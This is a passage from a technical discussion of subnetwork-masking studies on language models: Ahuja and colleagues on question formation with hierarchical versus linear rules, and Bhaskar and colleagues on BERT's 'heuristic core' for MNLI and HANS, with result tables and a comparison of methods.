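*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran et al., 2024) also trains masks on unseen structures, but it uses much smaller masks and runs the controls that the translation study lacks. Its main task is turning statements into questions. For example, "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" A model could get this answer by moving either the first auxiliary verb (the linear rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule). The two rules give different answers for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

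The question examples in training fit both rules, but the generalization examples fit only the hierarchical one. The score is how often the model begins the question with the right auxiliary. The language model has six layers with eight attention heads each and was trained from scratch. Ahuja and colleagues used the hard concrete distribution to learn masks over whole heads, so each mask has only 48 switches.

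They took a checkpoint after 15,000 training steps, when the model got 30% of the generalization examples right, and trained three masks on it.

| What the mask trained on | Accuracy on generalization examples (%) |
|---|---|
| No mask | 30 |
| The original, ambiguous training data | 23 |
| 100 generalization examples | 100 |
| The training data, with a reward for errors on the 100 examples | 0 |

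The last mask's subnetwork kept 100% accuracy on ordinary test sentences, so it behaves like the linear rule. The same weights therefore support two opposite behaviours, and the 100 examples determine which one the search finds.

These masks are too small to have memorized the answers. With four possible auxiliaries ("do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't"), 48 switches could store at most 24 arbitrary answers. The mask was trained on 100 examples and was right on a generalization set of 10,000. It could still have assembled a new rule by chance, since 48 switches can be set in about 280 trillion ways.

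The controls make that unlikely. All three searches failed on networks with random weights. Ahuja and colleagues also trained models with 10,000 added examples that fit only one of the two rules, which ruled out the other. These models have the same architecture and vocabulary and nearly the same training, but their data contradicts the excluded rule.

| Model | Mask for the hierarchical rule | Mask for the linear rule |
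|---|---|---|
| Trained on ambiguous data | Found | Found |
| Also trained on examples that fit only the hierarchical rule | Not needed, full model follows it | Not found |
| Also trained on examples that fit only the linear rule | Not found | Not needed, full model follows it |
| Random weights | Not found | Not found |

For the second row, they tried 128 combinations of search settings. No subnetwork scored below 25%, the result of guessing among the four auxiliaries. Unlike a random network, this model can do the task and lacks only the rule in question.

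In the third row, the mask did find subnetworks at some checkpoints that scored higher on the generalization examples, but they did very badly on ordinary sentences. A mask can thus improve a model's score on new structures even when the model hasn't learned the rule, while making it worse at sentences it could already handle. Kumon and Yanaka's subnetworks avoid this problem, since they keep at least 94% accuracy on ordinary sentences.

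Ahuja and colleagues could find the linear subnetwork from about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one from about step 9,000, when the full model scored only 5% on the generalization examples. They could still find both for most of the rest of training, even as the full model moved towards the hierarchical rule. The results also held for two verb agreement tasks.

With a single head per layer, both searches failed on average, although the full model generalized slightly better than one with four heads per layer (0.7 against 0.6). Ahuja and colleagues don't explain this. The searches may have failed because a mask over six heads can't separate two rules that share a head.

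### Masks that never saw the hard cases

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) studied what happens when the mask is trained without the new cases. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. A model can do well on MNLI by predicting "yes" whenever the sentences share many words. The HANS dataset is designed to expose this shortcut, with pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor".

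They froze the fine-tuned model and learned masks over its attention heads and MLP layers, training each subnetwork to match the full model's predictions. They used HANS only for testing. They ran twelve searches with different random seeds, each aiming to remove half of these components. The resulting subnetworks were all within 3 percentage points of the full model's accuracy on MNLI, but their accuracy on HANS varied greatly. The table gives accuracy in percent on two kinds of HANS pair for the full model and two of the subnetworks.

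| | "The doctor advised the president" → "The president advised the doctor" | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The actor ran" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 86.7 | 33.0 |
| Subnetwork 5 | 19.5 | 50.2 |
| Subnetwork 8 | 41.4 | 18.0 |

On the second kind of pair, the twelve subnetworks scored between 4.1% and 50.2%. Subnetwork 5 beat the full model by 17 points without seeing any HANS examples, though it was far worse on the first kind. A researcher who tested only the second kind and kept the best of the twelve could report that the full model has an ability it fails to use. Training the mask on examples of the new structure selects in the same way, but from far more subnetworks.

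The higher score may not reflect better reasoning. The right answer to every pair of this kind is "doesn't follow", so a subnetwork that gives this answer more often will score higher. Results for GPT-2 suggest such a shift. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed 60% of its parts instead of 40%, average accuracy on these pairs rose from 26.9% to 33.9%, but accuracy on two kinds of pair where the second sentence does follow fell from 98.1% to 85.3% and from 92.0% to 79.9%. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 has also learned shortcuts for detecting contradictions. A test on HANS therefore needs pairs with both answers, as does any generalization set used to judge a mask.

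Removing more of BERT made generalization worse. Subnetworks with 70% of the parts removed still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on HANS. No subnetwork missing more than 30% of the parts generalized as well as the full model.

Nine attention heads appeared in all the subnetworks at both sizes, including those that didn't generalize at all. Random selection would almost never produce even one such head. Four of the nine attend to words that occur in both sentences, so Bhaskar and colleagues call the group the heuristic core. Removing three of the nine from the full model reduced accuracy on the doctor-and-president pairs from 86.7% to 3.6%, while MNLI accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. These heads produce the shortcut when they act alone, but they also supply information that the rest of the model needs to avoid it.

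The same pattern appeared during training. The smallest subnetwork that matched the full model on HANS grew as the model began to generalize, while the smallest that matched it on MNLI stayed about the same size. BERT seems to have added heads to a shortcut instead of switching to a separate solution. The results for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, were similar, but Bhaskar and colleagues warn against applying them to much larger models.

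Ahuja and colleagues describe competing subnetworks and Bhaskar and colleagues a shared core, but the two findings aren't directly opposed. Ahuja and colleagues used training data that fits two exact rules, and they trained masks to isolate each rule. Bhaskar and colleagues used BERT, which learned from natural text before fine-tuning, and trained their masks only to reproduce the model's own predictions. The results agree where the searches are comparable. Ahuja and colleagues' mask trained on ordinary data lowered generalization from 30% to 23%, and Bhaskar and colleagues' masks lowered it on most HANS cases. In all three studies, the large and reliable improvements came from masks trained on correct answers for the new structure.

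A small mask can probably learn less from the answers it is trained on. Bhaskar and colleagues chose to mask whole heads partly because masks over single weights can be expressive enough to find subnetworks that behave completely differently from the full model. Kumon and Yanaka's transformer should have 36 attention heads, counting those that connect the encoder and decoder, so repeating the search with a mask over heads would need only 36 switches. If that mask also raised indirect-object accuracy from about 50% to 90%, it would be hard to argue that the mask had learned the rule itself. If it didn't, the model might lack the rule, or the mask might be too coarse to isolate it.
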